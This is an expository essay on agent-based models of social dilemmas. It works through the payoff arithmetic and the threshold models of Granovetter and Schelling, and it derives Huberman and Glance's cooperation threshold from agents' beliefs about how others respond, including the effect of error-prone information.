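# Modelling social dilemmas from individual beliefs: how expectations about others' responses produce group cooperation or defection

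## Why social dilemmas are modelled from the individual up

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person does better by not contributing to a common good, no matter what the others do, but everyone does better if all contribute than if none does. This definition follows Dawes (1980), *Social Dilemmas*, a review of the psychological research. Economists, political scientists, sociologists and psychologists study such situations, also under the names "collective action problem" and "free rider problem". In this literature, cooperating means giving up something of one's own to contribute, and defecting, or free riding, means withholding one's contribution and sharing in the good anyway.

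A household that recycles has the trouble of rinsing and sorting its bottles, while everybody benefits, including neighbours who throw everything in one bin. Public radio works the same way. The programmes improve as more listeners send money, but the station broadcasts to everyone whether or not they paid, so a listener who thinks it has enough can give nothing and notice no loss. Dawes gives the example of Eugene, Oregon, where residents were supposed to walk or cycle during pollution alerts. One more car makes a negligible difference to the air, and people who cycle breathe the drivers' exhaust.

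In 1993 and 1994, Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, developed a model of how groups in social dilemmas start or stop cooperating. They describe the dilemma with only three numbers. They set out the model in *The outbreak of cooperation* and several other technical papers, and then for general readers in *The Dynamics of Social Dilemmas*, published in Scientific American. Their *Beliefs and Cooperation* discusses both recycling and public radio.

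### The arithmetic of free riding

Let n be the size of the group, b the total benefit that one contribution creates, and c what it costs the contributor. Everyone shares the benefit equally, so one contribution is worth b/n to each member. A person's payoff is then

(b/n) × (number cooperating) − c, if the person cooperates,

and the same without the −c if the person defects.

The situation is a dilemma when b > c > b/n. Each member gains b − c if everyone contributes, but a contributor gets back only b/n from their own contribution, which is less than the c they put in.

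In a group of ten with b = 2.5 and c = 1, each contribution is worth 0.25 to every member. If all ten cooperate, each receives 2.5 and contributes 1, for a payoff of 1.5. If all defect, everyone gets 0. If nine cooperate and one defects, the defector receives 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 and contributes nothing, while each cooperator is left with 1.25.

| Others cooperating | Payoff from cooperating | Payoff from defecting |
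|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

The gap between the two columns is 0.75 in every row, because cooperating costs 1 and returns 0.25 to the cooperator, however many others join in. If one member of a fully cooperating group defects, that person gains 0.75 and the nine others lose 0.25 each, or 2.25 in all, so the group as a whole loses 1.5. With the same b and c, the dilemma arises only in groups of three or more. In a group of two, each person gets back 1.25 from a contribution that costs 1.

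### What game theory leaves open

If ten strangers face this choice once and never meet again, each loses 0.75 by cooperating, whatever the others do. One-shot reasoning therefore predicts that everyone will defect and get nothing. Dawes says, with some irony, that the theorist's job is then to point out where the dilemmas are and watch everyone defect. But *Formal Models of Collective Action* (Oliver, 1993), a review of the field by the sociologist Pamela Oliver, reports that a series of experiments by Marwell and Ames generally found free riding at about 50 per cent, well short of the predicted 100 per cent.

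Most of the dilemmas people care about also recur. The recycling bin goes out every week, and the radio station asks for money every year. When a dilemma recurs, today's choice may affect what others do later, so a loss of 0.75 now might be worth accepting. Huberman and Glance state that giving the future weight in a present choice is rational only if, and to the extent that, a person believes the choice will influence what others decide. The one-shot analysis cannot represent this belief.

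Game theory has a theory of repeated play, but its central result allows too many outcomes. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that nobody gains by abandoning their own plan while the others keep to theirs. According to the folk theorem (so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it), a game repeated without a fixed end has a great many equilibria. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, proved a version about observable behaviour. If the players care enough about the future, and the game allows them to be rewarded and punished, any sequence of choices over any finite number of rounds appears in some equilibrium.

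In this simple construction, everyone plans to follow the sequence to its end. If nobody strays, the group then settles permanently into an arrangement that is good for everyone, but if anybody strays, it settles permanently into one that is bad for everyone. For sufficiently patient players, no momentary gain from straying makes up for the difference. As Rasmusen writes, "Nothing can be excluded." For example, the theory allows a street to recycle for three years, give up, and then start again on alternate Tuesdays.

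A known last round removes the abundance of possible outcomes, but only by bringing back universal defection. Everyone defects in the last round because no later round can reward cooperation. Since everyone will defect then anyway, cooperating in the round before earns no reward either, so everyone defects there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round. This happens however many rounds there are, as long as the players know which one is last. Rasmusen compares a game of exactly eight rounds with a game that may stop after any round and lasts eight on average. After seven rounds, players of the first game have one round left, while players of the second, if it is still going, can expect eight more.

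So repetition either changes nothing or permits any outcome, and Rasmusen concludes that a modeller who favours one equilibrium has to show why it is better than the many others. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from many experiments on two-person dilemmas and found that cooperation is more likely to arise where an equilibrium can support it. But knowing which states could persist does not explain how a group reaches one of them. Huberman and Glance, in *Diversity and Collective Action*, ask whether a group that starts out cooperating, but is too large to keep it up, will slide into defection, and how soon. They also ask how long a large group of defectors will take to switch after it shrinks to a size at which cooperation would last. To answer these questions, one has to specify what the individuals do at each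 step.

### Two crowds and a checkerboard

The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the best-known reason for doubting that we can infer what a group will do from what its members want. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) considers decisions between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each. Its example is joining a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must have joined before that person will. At that point, the perceived benefits of joining begin to exceed the perceived costs.

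Suppose there are 100 people in a square, one with a threshold of 0, one with a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins because one person is now rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins because two are, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins because nobody has a threshold of 1.

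The average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second, a difference too small for any survey to detect. Yet, as Granovetter remarks, newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. The crowds differ because of a gap in the distribution of thresholds, which one can find only by running the process forward. At each step, the number rioting equals the number of people whose thresholds are no higher than the number rioting at the previous step. The first crowd therefore goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, while the second goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1.

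In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) used counters on a board to explore what happens when people care mildly about who lives next to them. In one trial, he scattered 138 counters of two types over 208 squares. If fewer than half of a counter's neighbours were of its own type, it moved to the nearest empty square where at least half were. At the start, about half of the average counter's neighbours were of its own type. When the moving stopped, the share was about four-fifths for one type and five-sixths for the other.

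No counter's preference in this exercise required such a segregated result. A regular alternating pattern would have satisfied every preference, with half of each counter's neighbours of each type, but the process produced nothing close to it. Schelling writes that there is "no simple correspondence of individual incentive to collective results". We therefore cannot predict from residents' mild preferences that a town will be segregated, or conclude that people in a segregated town have strong preferences. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, a later paper by Schelling, opens with professional hockey players who went without helmets even after a stick injured one player's brain. Some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. According to a press report of the time, helmets would spread only through fear or a rule that made everyone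 wear one.

### What an agent-based model has to specify

Schelling moved his counters by hand. In an agent-based model, a computer simulates each individual's decisions one by one, and the group's behaviour emerges from them. "Agent" here means only a simulated decision-maker with a rule to follow. The modeller writes no rule for the group, so whether it tips, splits or gets stuck depends on what the agents do.

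The drawback is that the modeller must specify everything that goes into an individual's decision. The first element is the payoffs, which the formula above gives. The second is what each agent knows. Huberman and Glance's agents cannot see one another's efforts, but each knows the payoff formula and can use its own payoff to work out how many cooperated. In the group of ten, a cooperator whose payoff is 0.75 adds back the cost of 1, divides the resulting 1.75 by the 0.25 that each contribution is worth, and concludes that seven people cooperated. (In their full model, this inference can be wrong or out of date.) The agents also need beliefs about the future and a rule for choosing based on all of these. Huberman and Glance's agents cooperate when they expect to gain by it over the time they look ahead.

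Timing is the item that is easiest to forget, along with the starting point of a run. Agents may all reconsider at once or one at a time, in a fixed or random order. Schelling found that the order of moves strongly affected the particular pattern on the board, but not its general character. The starting point can matter even more. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, a survey of these models, contrasts Schelling's later work, which solved for the states in which a group could remain, with Granovetter's, which asked where a group ends up if nobody is taking part at the start. Granovetter's second crowd would keep rioting if all 100 members somehow began at once, but it cannot reach that state if nobody is rioting at the start.

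### Two kinds of belief

Of these items, beliefs need the most care, because the word covers two different things. One is a person's belief about what others will do, for example that seven of the ten will contribute next month. The other is a person's belief about how others will respond to his or her own actions, for example that two of those seven will stop contributing if he or she does. The two are easy to confuse, and they have very different consequences in a social dilemma.

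If a member of the group of ten is sure that the nine others will contribute every month for years, whatever she does, she gets 2.25 a month by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. If she is sure that none of them ever will, she gets 0 by defecting and −0.75 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 0.75 a month in both cases and under any forecast in between, however many months ahead she looks. So if she cares only about her own payoff, no belief about what others will do, however optimistic, gives her a reason to contribute.

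Contributing can be worthwhile for a person who believes others will respond by contributing too. If she thinks her contribution will bring in three people who would otherwise stay out, the four contributions together return 4 × 0.25 = 1 to her, which exactly covers her cost. With a fourth recruit, she has a net gain of 0.25 a month. Since she may expect the recruits to join gradually, her decision also depends on how far ahead she looks.

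Granovetter's and Schelling's models contain no beliefs about how others will respond. Granovetter's potential rioter considers how many people have joined, not how many might follow, and Schelling says explicitly that nobody in his model anticipates the movements of others. A riot can be modelled without such beliefs because joining becomes worthwhile in itself once the crowd is big enough. In a social dilemma, contributing never becomes worthwhile on the payoffs alone, so a threshold for cooperating has to come from something else. In Huberman and Glance's model, it comes from agents' beliefs about how others will respond. Agents think their example has more influence when more people are already cooperating, so they cooperate once the perceived fraction cooperating passes a critical value. The expectation function represents this belief by giving the strength of an agent's supposed influence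 at each level of cooperation.

There is another possible source. Dawes held that people cooperate only if they have some reason to believe that others will not defect. In his account, this belief can lead people to cooperate because they also act on altruism, conscience and social norms, which the payoffs leave out. Someone who contributes only when most others do might be acting for either reason, and an observer could not tell which.

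Experimenters can try to separate them by asking. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, had people play repeated two-person dilemmas and asked what they expected the other player to do. From the answers they recovered beliefs about the other's whole strategy, meaning the plan for how to act after any history of play. That plan includes how the other player would respond to one's own move. In the 2021 version of the paper, they report that the same belief about the other's action led to different choices in games of fixed length and games with an open end. People were evidently not going only by a forecast of the other player's move. Gill and Rosokha (2024), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked directly about others' strategies and found that the answers strongly predicted who cooperated. Both studies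 concern pairs, where it is much easier to believe that one influences "the others" than it is among the listeners of a radio station.

### Can such a model produce anything?

The folk theorem was criticised for ruling nothing out, but a modeller who can choose the payoffs, the beliefs, the decision rule and the timing can presumably get almost any result too. Oliver's review shows that this is a practical problem. One author whose model she examined had said that it behaved differently under different parameters, and that he had picked those that seemed to give "plausible results", meaning those that fitted his single case. In another set of models, most of the coefficients seemed arbitrary to her, and nobody had checked what happened when they changed.

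She points out that any model that divides a payoff by the size of the group, as b/n does, builds in the result that cooperation gets harder as the group grows. The division is reasonable for a good that people use up by sharing, and Huberman and Glance say they have divisible goods in mind. It fits public radio, which they use as an example elsewhere, less well. An extra listener takes nothing from the others, and a contribution that improves the programmes improves them for everyone, so the total benefit b rises with n and b/n need not shrink. Their model implies that cooperation fails above a certain group size in good part because it holds b fixed.

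A model can reproduce a pattern without explaining it. In the notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls Schelling's model extremely beautiful and profound about how individual actions can add up to what nobody wants, but adds that it has "absolutely nothing to do" with how racial segregation in America actually came about. Schelling was more careful than many who cite him. He set aside organised discrimination and economic causes at the outset, without claiming that they mattered less, and said the version of the model with people in a line was too abstract and artificial to depict anyone actually choosing a house.

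Huberman and Glance answer the general objection by saying that the bottom-up approach can yield valuable insights as long as one constructs the model carefully and makes its assumptions and limitations clear. A clearly stated assumption can still be a bad one, but stating it lets other people change it and check whether the results hold. In a footnote to *Diversity and Collective Action*, Huberman and Glance call the mathematical form they chose for expectations "somewhat arbitrary", and claim that other forms give similar dynamics provided that people believe their influence keeps rising with the fraction cooperating. *Beliefs and Cooperation* instead models agents who think their influence fades once nearly everyone cooperates. With up-to-date information these agents behave much as before, but when the information is old enough, steady cooperation gives way to oscillations and chaos.

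## Choosing what agents believe about how others will respond

In *Beliefs and Cooperation*, Huberman and Glance model agents who each believe that contributing will make others more likely to contribute, and that defecting will make others more likely to defect. The agents expect this influence to be weaker in larger groups and to depend on how many people already cooperate. Huberman and Glance leave the exact form of that dependence open, and the modeller specifies it by choosing the expectation function E(f).

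To justify the effect of group size, they describe a student who would rather skip a lecture. Nobody will notice the absence in an audience of 500, but in a seminar of ten the student may have to face the professor. Each person's choice also has less effect on payoffs in a larger group. With b = 2.5, it changes each other member's payoff by 0.25 in a group of ten but by only 0.005 in a group of 500, so the others have much less to react to.

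People do seem to feel this way, even when they have no reason to. In two of the four social dilemma experiments in Kerr's *Illusions of efficacy* (1989), group size made no difference to how much a participant could affect the group's chance of obtaining the common good, yet participants still felt more effective in smaller groups. Kerr studied people's effect on the outcome, not on one another, so this supports the assumption only indirectly. In a related paper, *Organizational Fluidity and Sustainable Cooperation*, Glance and Huberman also let influence weaken with social distance, since a neighbour's burning compost heap bothers people more than one across town.

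The idea that cooperation encourages cooperation has weaker support. Huberman and Glance cite Quattrone and Tversky's finding, from research on voting, that many people treat their own choice as a sign of what others will choose, even though it doesn't cause those choices. But someone who reasons this way should expect the full difference in others' choices at once, while the model's agents expect it to build up gradually. It would build up gradually if people imitated one another or a norm took hold, the mechanisms Huberman and Glance mention in *Diversity and Collective Action*.

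Economists had already considered beliefs about other people's responses, and had predicted less cooperation. Sugden (1985), in *Consistent conjectures and voluntary contributions to public goods*, argued that if such beliefs are correct, each person will expect others to give less when he gives more, and that under most reasonable assumptions nobody then gives anything. Huberman and Glance's agents, by contrast, act on their belief whether or not it is true. McGinty (2021), in *Rational conjectures and evolutionary beliefs in public goods games*, had players choose their beliefs before choosing how much to give, and found that a player does better individually by not treating the others' contributions as fixed.

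### Five classes of belief

Huberman and Glance sort possible beliefs into five classes by the shape of E(f). They intend their curves to be representative, and expect an agent's beliefs to mix the classes, often with one dominating.

With flat expectations, E(f) is a constant. The agent thinks it has the same influence whether everyone cooperates or nobody does.

With bandwagon expectations, E(f) rises in proportion to f. The reasoning is that contributors form a core group who react more sensitively than free riders to changes in the amount of the common good. A defection among contributors should therefore spread quickly, while a lone contributor among free riders will persuade few others to contribute. This reasoning is more convincing for defection than for cooperation. Contributors can react to a new defector by stopping their own contributions, but a new contributor can't prompt them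 to join because they are already contributing. The model nonetheless gives both kinds of influence the same strength.

Huberman and Glance illustrate bandwagon expectations with recycling. If you read that a small town in Oregon has started a recycling programme, you are unmoved. When cities all over your state have programmes and recycled products fill the shops, the benefits seem more real. If some places later cut back because of the expense, you think of your wasted effort, imagine other towns reaching the same conclusion, and waver.

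Huberman and Glance added opportunistic expectations in 1994 because the bandwagon belief contradicted many people's intuition that people are very likely to free ride when everyone else cooperates. Under opportunistic expectations, E(f) is proportional to f(1 − f), which is largest at f = 1/2 and small when f is near 0 or 1. Their example is a public radio listener who gives nothing because the station seems to have enough.

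The newspaper reader is forecasting what other towns will do, and the radio listener is judging whether the station has enough money. Neither belief is about influence on other people. They become beliefs about responses only if the reader also thinks that others would recycle less if she stopped, and the listener thinks that other listeners would keep paying if he did not pay.

In the remaining two classes, agents think they have a lot of influence even when hardly anyone cooperates. With contrarian expectations, E(f) is proportional to 1 − f, so agents expect the most influence when nobody cooperates and less as others join. (Huberman and Glance label the graph of this class "contrarian" but call it "inverse" in the caption.) Extreme expectations are also high when cooperation is very low. Huberman and Glance set both classes aside as unrealistic, because a single contributor among free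 riders would expect to win people over at a high rate.

That seems right for a street where nobody recycles, but not everywhere. In Granovetter's crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the person who acts when nobody else is acting leads the other 99 to join, and would have been right to expect that. Opportunistic agents also keep half of the contrarian belief, since they expect their influence to fall as more people join once cooperation passes a middling level.

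Sunitiyoso and Matsumoto (2009) later used these classes too, in *Modelling a social dilemma of mode choice based on commuters' expectations*, to simulate how commuters choose to travel. In their model, cooperation became possible when commuters had optimistic bandwagon expectations, interacted in groups and had a strong tendency to conform.

### Comparing two futures

To decide, an agent imagines one future in which it cooperates and another in which it defects. At any moment, the gap is the fraction of the group cooperating in the first future minus the fraction cooperating in the second. When the agent makes its choice, the gap is 1/n, because the two futures differ by one person. It then grows as the agent's example spreads. Huberman and Glance assume that after a time t the gap is

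1 − (1 − 1/n) exp(−αE(f)t/n).

Here α is the reevaluation rate, the average rate at which an agent reconsiders its choice, and f is the fraction the agent perceives as cooperating. The gap starts at 1/n and approaches 1, which would mean everybody cooperating in one future and nobody in the other. It grows quickly if E(f) is large and slowly if the group is large. If E(f) is zero, it stays at 1/n.

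What the gap represents depends on how many members of the group already cooperate. If everyone does, the agent's contribution cannot bring in anyone new, so the whole gap comes from the collapse in cooperation that the agent thinks its defection would cause. If hardly anyone does, most of the gap comes from the new cooperators the agent hopes to attract.

Everyone receives b times the fraction cooperating, so the gap is worth b × gap to the agent per unit of time. Cooperating costs c per unit of time, so the agent's net gain from it is b × gap − c. This starts at b/n − c, the loss from the one-shot dilemma, and becomes positive once the gap exceeds c/b, which is 0.4 when b = 2.5 and c = 1. In the group of ten, a gap of 0.4 is the agent plus three recruits, the same break-even point as before.

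The agent gives later gains less weight, multiplying a gain at time t by exp(−t/H), where H is the horizon length. A gain at t = H counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and later gains still count for something. Huberman and Glance relate H to δ, the agent's estimate of the chance that the interaction survives each period, by H = 1/(1 − δ). A horizon of 50 corresponds to a 98 per cent chance of survival, and one of 9.5 to about 89 per cent.

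Take a bandwagon agent with E(f) = f in a group of 12, with b = 2.5, c = 1, α = 1 and H = 9.5. If it perceives that everyone is cooperating, it expects the following:

| Time ahead | Gap | Gain from cooperating, per unit of time | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | −0.79 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 0.12 |

The agent expects cooperation to bring losses for about five periods and gains after that. To decide whether the later gains make up for the early losses, it adds up the weighted gains and losses over the whole future.

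### From the sum to a threshold

The sum is the integral of exp(−t/H) × (b × gap − c) from t = 0 onwards. It has a constant part and a part that fades.

The constant part is b − c, the gain per unit of time once the gap has reached 1. The integral of exp(−t/H) is H, so this part contributes H(b − c).

The fading part is −b(1 − 1/n) exp(−αE(f)t/n), the benefit still missing because the gap has not yet reached 1. Multiplying it by the weight exp(−t/H) gives a single exponential that decays at the rate 1/H + αE(f)/n. The integral of that exponential is 1 divided by the rate, or nH/(n + HαE(f)). Multiplying by b(1 − 1/n) gives Hb(n − 1)/(n + HαE(f)).

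The net benefit of cooperating is therefore

H(b − c) − Hb(n − 1)/(n + HαE(f)).

For the agent in the table, the net benefit is 14.25 − 12.15 = 2.10, so the agent cooperates. If it perceives only half the group cooperating, E(f) falls to 0.5, the gap opens half as fast, and the early losses last about ten periods instead of five. The net benefit is then −1.35, so the agent defects.

An agent cooperates when the net benefit is positive. Dividing by H and multiplying by n + HαE(f), both of which are positive, turns this condition into

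(b − c)(n + HαE(f)) > b(n − 1).

Taking (b − c)n from both sides leaves nc − b on the right, so an agent cooperates when E(f) is greater than

E_crit = (nc − b)/(Hα(b − c)).

If E(f) is below this cooperation threshold the agent defects, and if the two are exactly equal it chooses at random.

The formula gives the right answers in simple cases. If b/n is greater than c, there is no dilemma. The threshold is then negative, and an agent cooperates even if it thinks it has no influence. In a dilemma the threshold is positive, so an agent with E(f) = 0 defects however far ahead it looks. As H shrinks towards zero, the threshold grows without limit, and the agent defects as it would in a single encounter.

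The threshold depends on H and α only through their product. Doubling either how far ahead an agent looks (H) or how often it expects people to reconsider (α) halves the threshold.

### What the threshold means for particular groups

With b = 2.5, c = 1, α = 1 and H = 9.5, the threshold is 3.5/14.25, or about 0.25, for a group of six and 9.5/14.25, or about 0.67, for a group of 12. A bandwagon agent, for which E(f) is simply f, cooperates in the group of six if it perceives at least two cooperators. In the group of 12 it needs to perceive at least nine, and at eight it chooses at random. Since E(f) cannot exceed 1 for such an agent, it never cooperates in a group large enough to raise the threshold above 1.

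These counts include the agent itself, because it infers the number of cooperators from its own payoff, which includes the return on its own contribution. In the group of six, a cooperator needs only one other cooperator to keep cooperating, but a defector needs two others to start. The rule therefore gives each agent a slight tendency to keep doing what it is doing. This tendency disappears if agents are programmed to count only the others.

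For opportunistic agents, Huberman and Glance use E(f) = 4f(1 − f), which peaks at 1 when half the group cooperates. For a group of ten with a horizon of 10, the threshold is 7.5/15 = 0.5. E(f) exceeds this threshold only when f is between 0.146 and 0.854, so an agent cooperates if it perceives between two and eight cooperators out of ten. It defects if it perceives one, because it expects too few others to follow it, or if it perceives nine or ten, because it thinks its own defection would hardly matter.

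With the same numbers, the other classes give other rules.

| Belief | E(f) | Cooperates in a group of ten when it perceives |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | a constant | any number, if the constant exceeds 0.5; otherwise never |
| Bandwagon | f | six or more cooperators |
| Opportunistic | 4f(1 − f) | two to eight cooperators |
| Contrarian | 1 − f | four or fewer cooperators |

Without the factor of 4 in the opportunistic function, E(f) would never rise above 0.25, and no opportunistic agent in this group would cooperate. With it, opportunistic agents think they have more influence than bandwagon agents think they have whenever cooperation is below three-quarters, and about four times as much when it is close to zero. Huberman and Glance describe the two beliefs as similar when few people cooperate. The functions have a similar shape there, but in this group opportunistic agents join once there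 are two cooperators and bandwagon agents only once there are six. Any difference between the two classes is therefore partly due to the opportunistic function being steeper.

### Where conditional cooperation comes from

A bandwagon agent believes that its influence grows with the number of agents cooperating. Its decision rule is simply to contribute if the net benefit is positive, but this belief makes it a conditional cooperator, which contributes if it perceives that enough others do.

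Huberman and Glance compare the result to tit-for-tat, a two-player strategy in which each player follows a fixed rule of copying the other's last move. Their agents behave similarly towards a whole group, but do so by weighing gains and losses. Huberman and Glance conclude that conditional cooperation is a rational strategy, which is true for agents who hold the belief.

How agents respond to others' cooperation depends almost entirely on the expectation function the modeller chooses. Any function that keeps rising with f produces agents that cooperate when f is above some level and defect when it is below, provided that the threshold lies within the function's range. Under the same decision rule, a flat function produces agents that ignore what others do, and a contrarian function produces agents that stop contributing when too many others join in. The modeller therefore assumes a belief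 that leads directly to conditional cooperation, even though the decision rule doesn't include it. The derivation also gives the level at which agents switch and shows how that level changes with group size, horizon, benefit and cost.

### The modeller's other choices

Huberman and Glance claim in *Diversity and Collective Action* that other formulas would give similar dynamics. This is reasonable if they mean the range of things groups can do. For a particular group, however, how fast the gap grows can determine the outcome. If the gap grew half as fast, the threshold for the group of 12 would double from 0.67 to 1.33, and no bandwagon agent in it would ever cooperate.

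Whether agents cooperate depends heavily on how quickly they expect others to respond. They write that a member expects its action to win over roughly f/n additional members in each period. In the formula, however, the gap initially opens by about f/n of the whole group per period, which is close to f members. If the formula followed the description literally, the gap would open n times more slowly. The thresholds would then be about 1.5 for the group of six and 8 for the group of 12, and bandwagon agents would defect in both.

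The number of people that agents expect to sway therefore does not shrink as the group grows, although their share of the group does. In a fully cooperating group, a bandwagon agent expects at first to sway nearly one person per period, whether the group has 12 members or 500. Larger groups have higher thresholds because b is fixed, so each person swayed is worth less to the agent.

If b grows with the group instead, the effect of size reverses. Suppose each contribution returns 0.25 to every member regardless of group size, with c = 1, α = 1 and H = 10. The threshold is 0.5 in a group of ten, as before, but falls to about 0.31 in a group of 100. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reaches a similar result with a different model. Participants in its experiments divided tokens between a private account and a group account that paid every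 member. The model assumes that a person contributes partly as a signal to others, and that the signal succeeds if she earns more in the next round than she would if everybody free rode. When each token in the group account returns 0.30 to every member, a contributor in a group of ten needs the others to contribute an average of 0.26 tokens each for every token she contributes, compared with about 0.02 in a group of 100. At that rate of return, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more on average than groups of four and ten.

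Huberman and Glance call their linear benefits "a simple, but general limit", but their derivation relies on every contribution being worth the same amount. This lets an agent consider only the difference in cooperation between the future where it cooperates and the one where it defects, not the level in either. Some goods, like the one in Kerr's first experiment, need a minimum number of contributors. For such a good, three more contributors could be worth a great deal if they carried the group past the minimum, and nothing otherwise. An agent would then have to forecast the level of cooperation in both futures, and the simple threshold for deciding whether to cooperate would no longer apply.

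The forecast also holds E(f) at its present value. An opportunistic agent in a half-cooperating group therefore imagines the gap growing as if its influence stayed at full strength, although it believes that its influence fades as cooperation spreads. The agent also counts the cost c over the whole future, as if it were choosing now between always and never contributing, even though it will reconsider at the rate α, like everyone else.

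Every agent in the basic model has the same expectation function and the same horizon, which Huberman and Glance assume "for simplicity". They let agents differ by raising or lowering each one's threshold. In *Beliefs and Cooperation*, these differences also represent social norms, personal morality and ways of life, so someone who contributes out of conscience is modelled as an agent with an unusually low threshold.

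## Adding uncertain information and finding where the group settles

An agent's threshold determines how it responds to the cooperation it perceives. In Huberman and Glance's full model, that perception can be wrong because agents sometimes fail to do what they intend. An agent that intends to cooperate succeeds with probability p, called the accuracy, and otherwise has the same effect as a defector. An agent that intends to defect contributes by accident with probability 1 − p. Huberman and Glance suggest that these errors come from unforeseen obstacles and from occasional bad decisions by people who cannot work everything out, and they assume that each error is independent of the others.

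Huberman and Glance cite Bendor and Mookherjee's *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action* (1987), which showed that conditional cooperation can ease a repeated dilemma if all players perfectly monitor how individual choices affect group payoffs. They drop the assumption of perfect monitoring.

### What an agent sees when choices misfire

Agents still calculate the number of cooperators exactly from their own payoffs, but the result now counts only contributions that took effect. Suppose nine members of a group of 12 intend to cooperate. If one of the nine fails to contribute and no defector contributes by accident, every member concludes that eight are cooperating. The member whose contribution failed still pays the cost c, because it applies to the intention to cooperate.

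Let f be the fraction of the group that intends to cooperate. On average, a share p of the cooperators and a share 1 − p of the defectors contribute in effect, so the mean perceived fraction is

pf + (1 − p)(1 − f).

The perceived fraction equals f when p = 1. When p = 0.5, it is one half whatever anyone intends. For p between these values, errors pull the perceived fraction towards one half, so the group looks less cooperative than it is when most members cooperate and more cooperative than it is when most defect.

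Individual readings scatter around this mean. Each member's effective choice has variance p(1 − p), whether the member meant to cooperate or defect. The total of n independent choices has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n to get a fraction divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The scatter therefore shrinks as the group grows, but group size doesn't change how strongly the mean is pulled towards one half.

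The agents treat the fraction they perceive as accurate, although an agent that knew p could correct the average bias by subtracting 1 − p from that fraction and dividing the result by 2p − 1. They also ignore the chance that their own contribution will fail. At p = 0.5, contributing does nothing for the common good, but agents in a small enough group would keep contributing because the formula for the threshold does not contain p.

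### The probability of choosing to cooperate

Since readings vary, two agents with the same threshold can make different choices in the same group. Let ρ(f) be the probability that an agent who reconsiders will choose to cooperate when a fraction f intends to. For a bandwagon agent with E(f) = f, this is the probability that the perceived fraction exceeds E_crit. In a large group the perceived fraction roughly follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, which gives

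ρ(f) = Φ([pf + (1 − p)(1 − f) − E_crit] / √(p(1 − p)/n)).

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. It is 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.84 at z = 1 and about 0.98 at z = 2.

In the group of 12 with H = 9.5, the threshold is 0.67. Suppose p = 0.93 and nine members intend to cooperate, so f = 0.75. The mean perceived fraction is then 0.93 × 0.75 + 0.07 × 0.25 = 0.715. The variance is 0.93 × 0.07/12 = 0.0054, so the standard deviation is 0.074, or a little under one person. The mean is 0.048 above the threshold, which is 0.66 standard deviations, and Φ(0.66) is about 0.74.

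For a group this small one can also count the cases directly. The probability that nine or more contributions take effect is 0.59, and the probability that exactly eight do is 0.30. At eight the agent is exactly at its threshold and tosses a coin, so it cooperates with probability 0.59 + 0.15, again 0.74. (The approximation does less well at the extremes, where errors are rare, and this matters for how long a state lasts.)

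The same calculation for other levels of cooperation gives:

| Intend to cooperate, out of 12 | f | Mean perceived fraction | ρ(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.9998 |

Without errors, ρ(f) would jump straight from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Errors turn the jump into a steep slope.

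Opportunistic agents need a different formula, because they cooperate only when the perceived fraction lies between two levels. Huberman and Glance use one expression for both kinds of agent. They evaluate E at the mean perceived fraction, subtract E_crit and divide by a single uncertainty parameter. This suits a bandwagon agent, whose E(f) is f itself. But if E(f) = 4f(1 − f), as in the opportunistic group of ten with a threshold of 0.5, a small error in f near the upper level of 0.854 produces an error almost three times as large in E. It is safer to calculate the probability that the perceived fraction falls between the two levels.

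### An equation for the average

To find out where the group goes, one needs to know how f changes as agents reconsider. In a short time dt, each agent reconsiders with probability α dt. Cooperators who reconsider switch to defection with probability 1 − ρ(f), which lowers f by αf(1 − ρ(f)) dt. Defectors who reconsider switch to cooperation with probability ρ(f), which raises f by α(1 − f)ρ(f) dt. When one subtracts the losses from the gains, the terms containing the product of f and ρ(f) cancel, leaving

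df/dt = −α[f − ρ(f)].

The fraction cooperating thus moves towards the fraction that would cooperate if everyone reconsidered now. In the group of 12 with nine cooperating and α = 1, cooperators switch to defecting at a rate of 9 × 0.26, or about 2.30 per unit of time, and defectors switch to cooperating at 3 × 0.74, or about 2.23. The number of cooperators therefore falls by only 0.07 per unit of time on average.

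The equation relies on what physicists call a mean-field approximation, in which each individual responds to the average state of the group rather than to particular others. Huberman and Glance explicitly assume that the group is large and that the average value of a function is close to the function's value at the average. The equation also assumes that information is up to date. When information is old, agents who reconsider now respond to an earlier value of f.

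The equation is not specific to cooperation. *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics* applies the same form to agents choosing between two resources, with f as the fraction using one of them. That paper ignores random fluctuations because they shrink as the number of agents grows, but they are large in a group of 12. When nine of the 12 are cooperating, the equation predicts a slow decline, but the next agent to switch is almost as likely to start cooperating as to stop.

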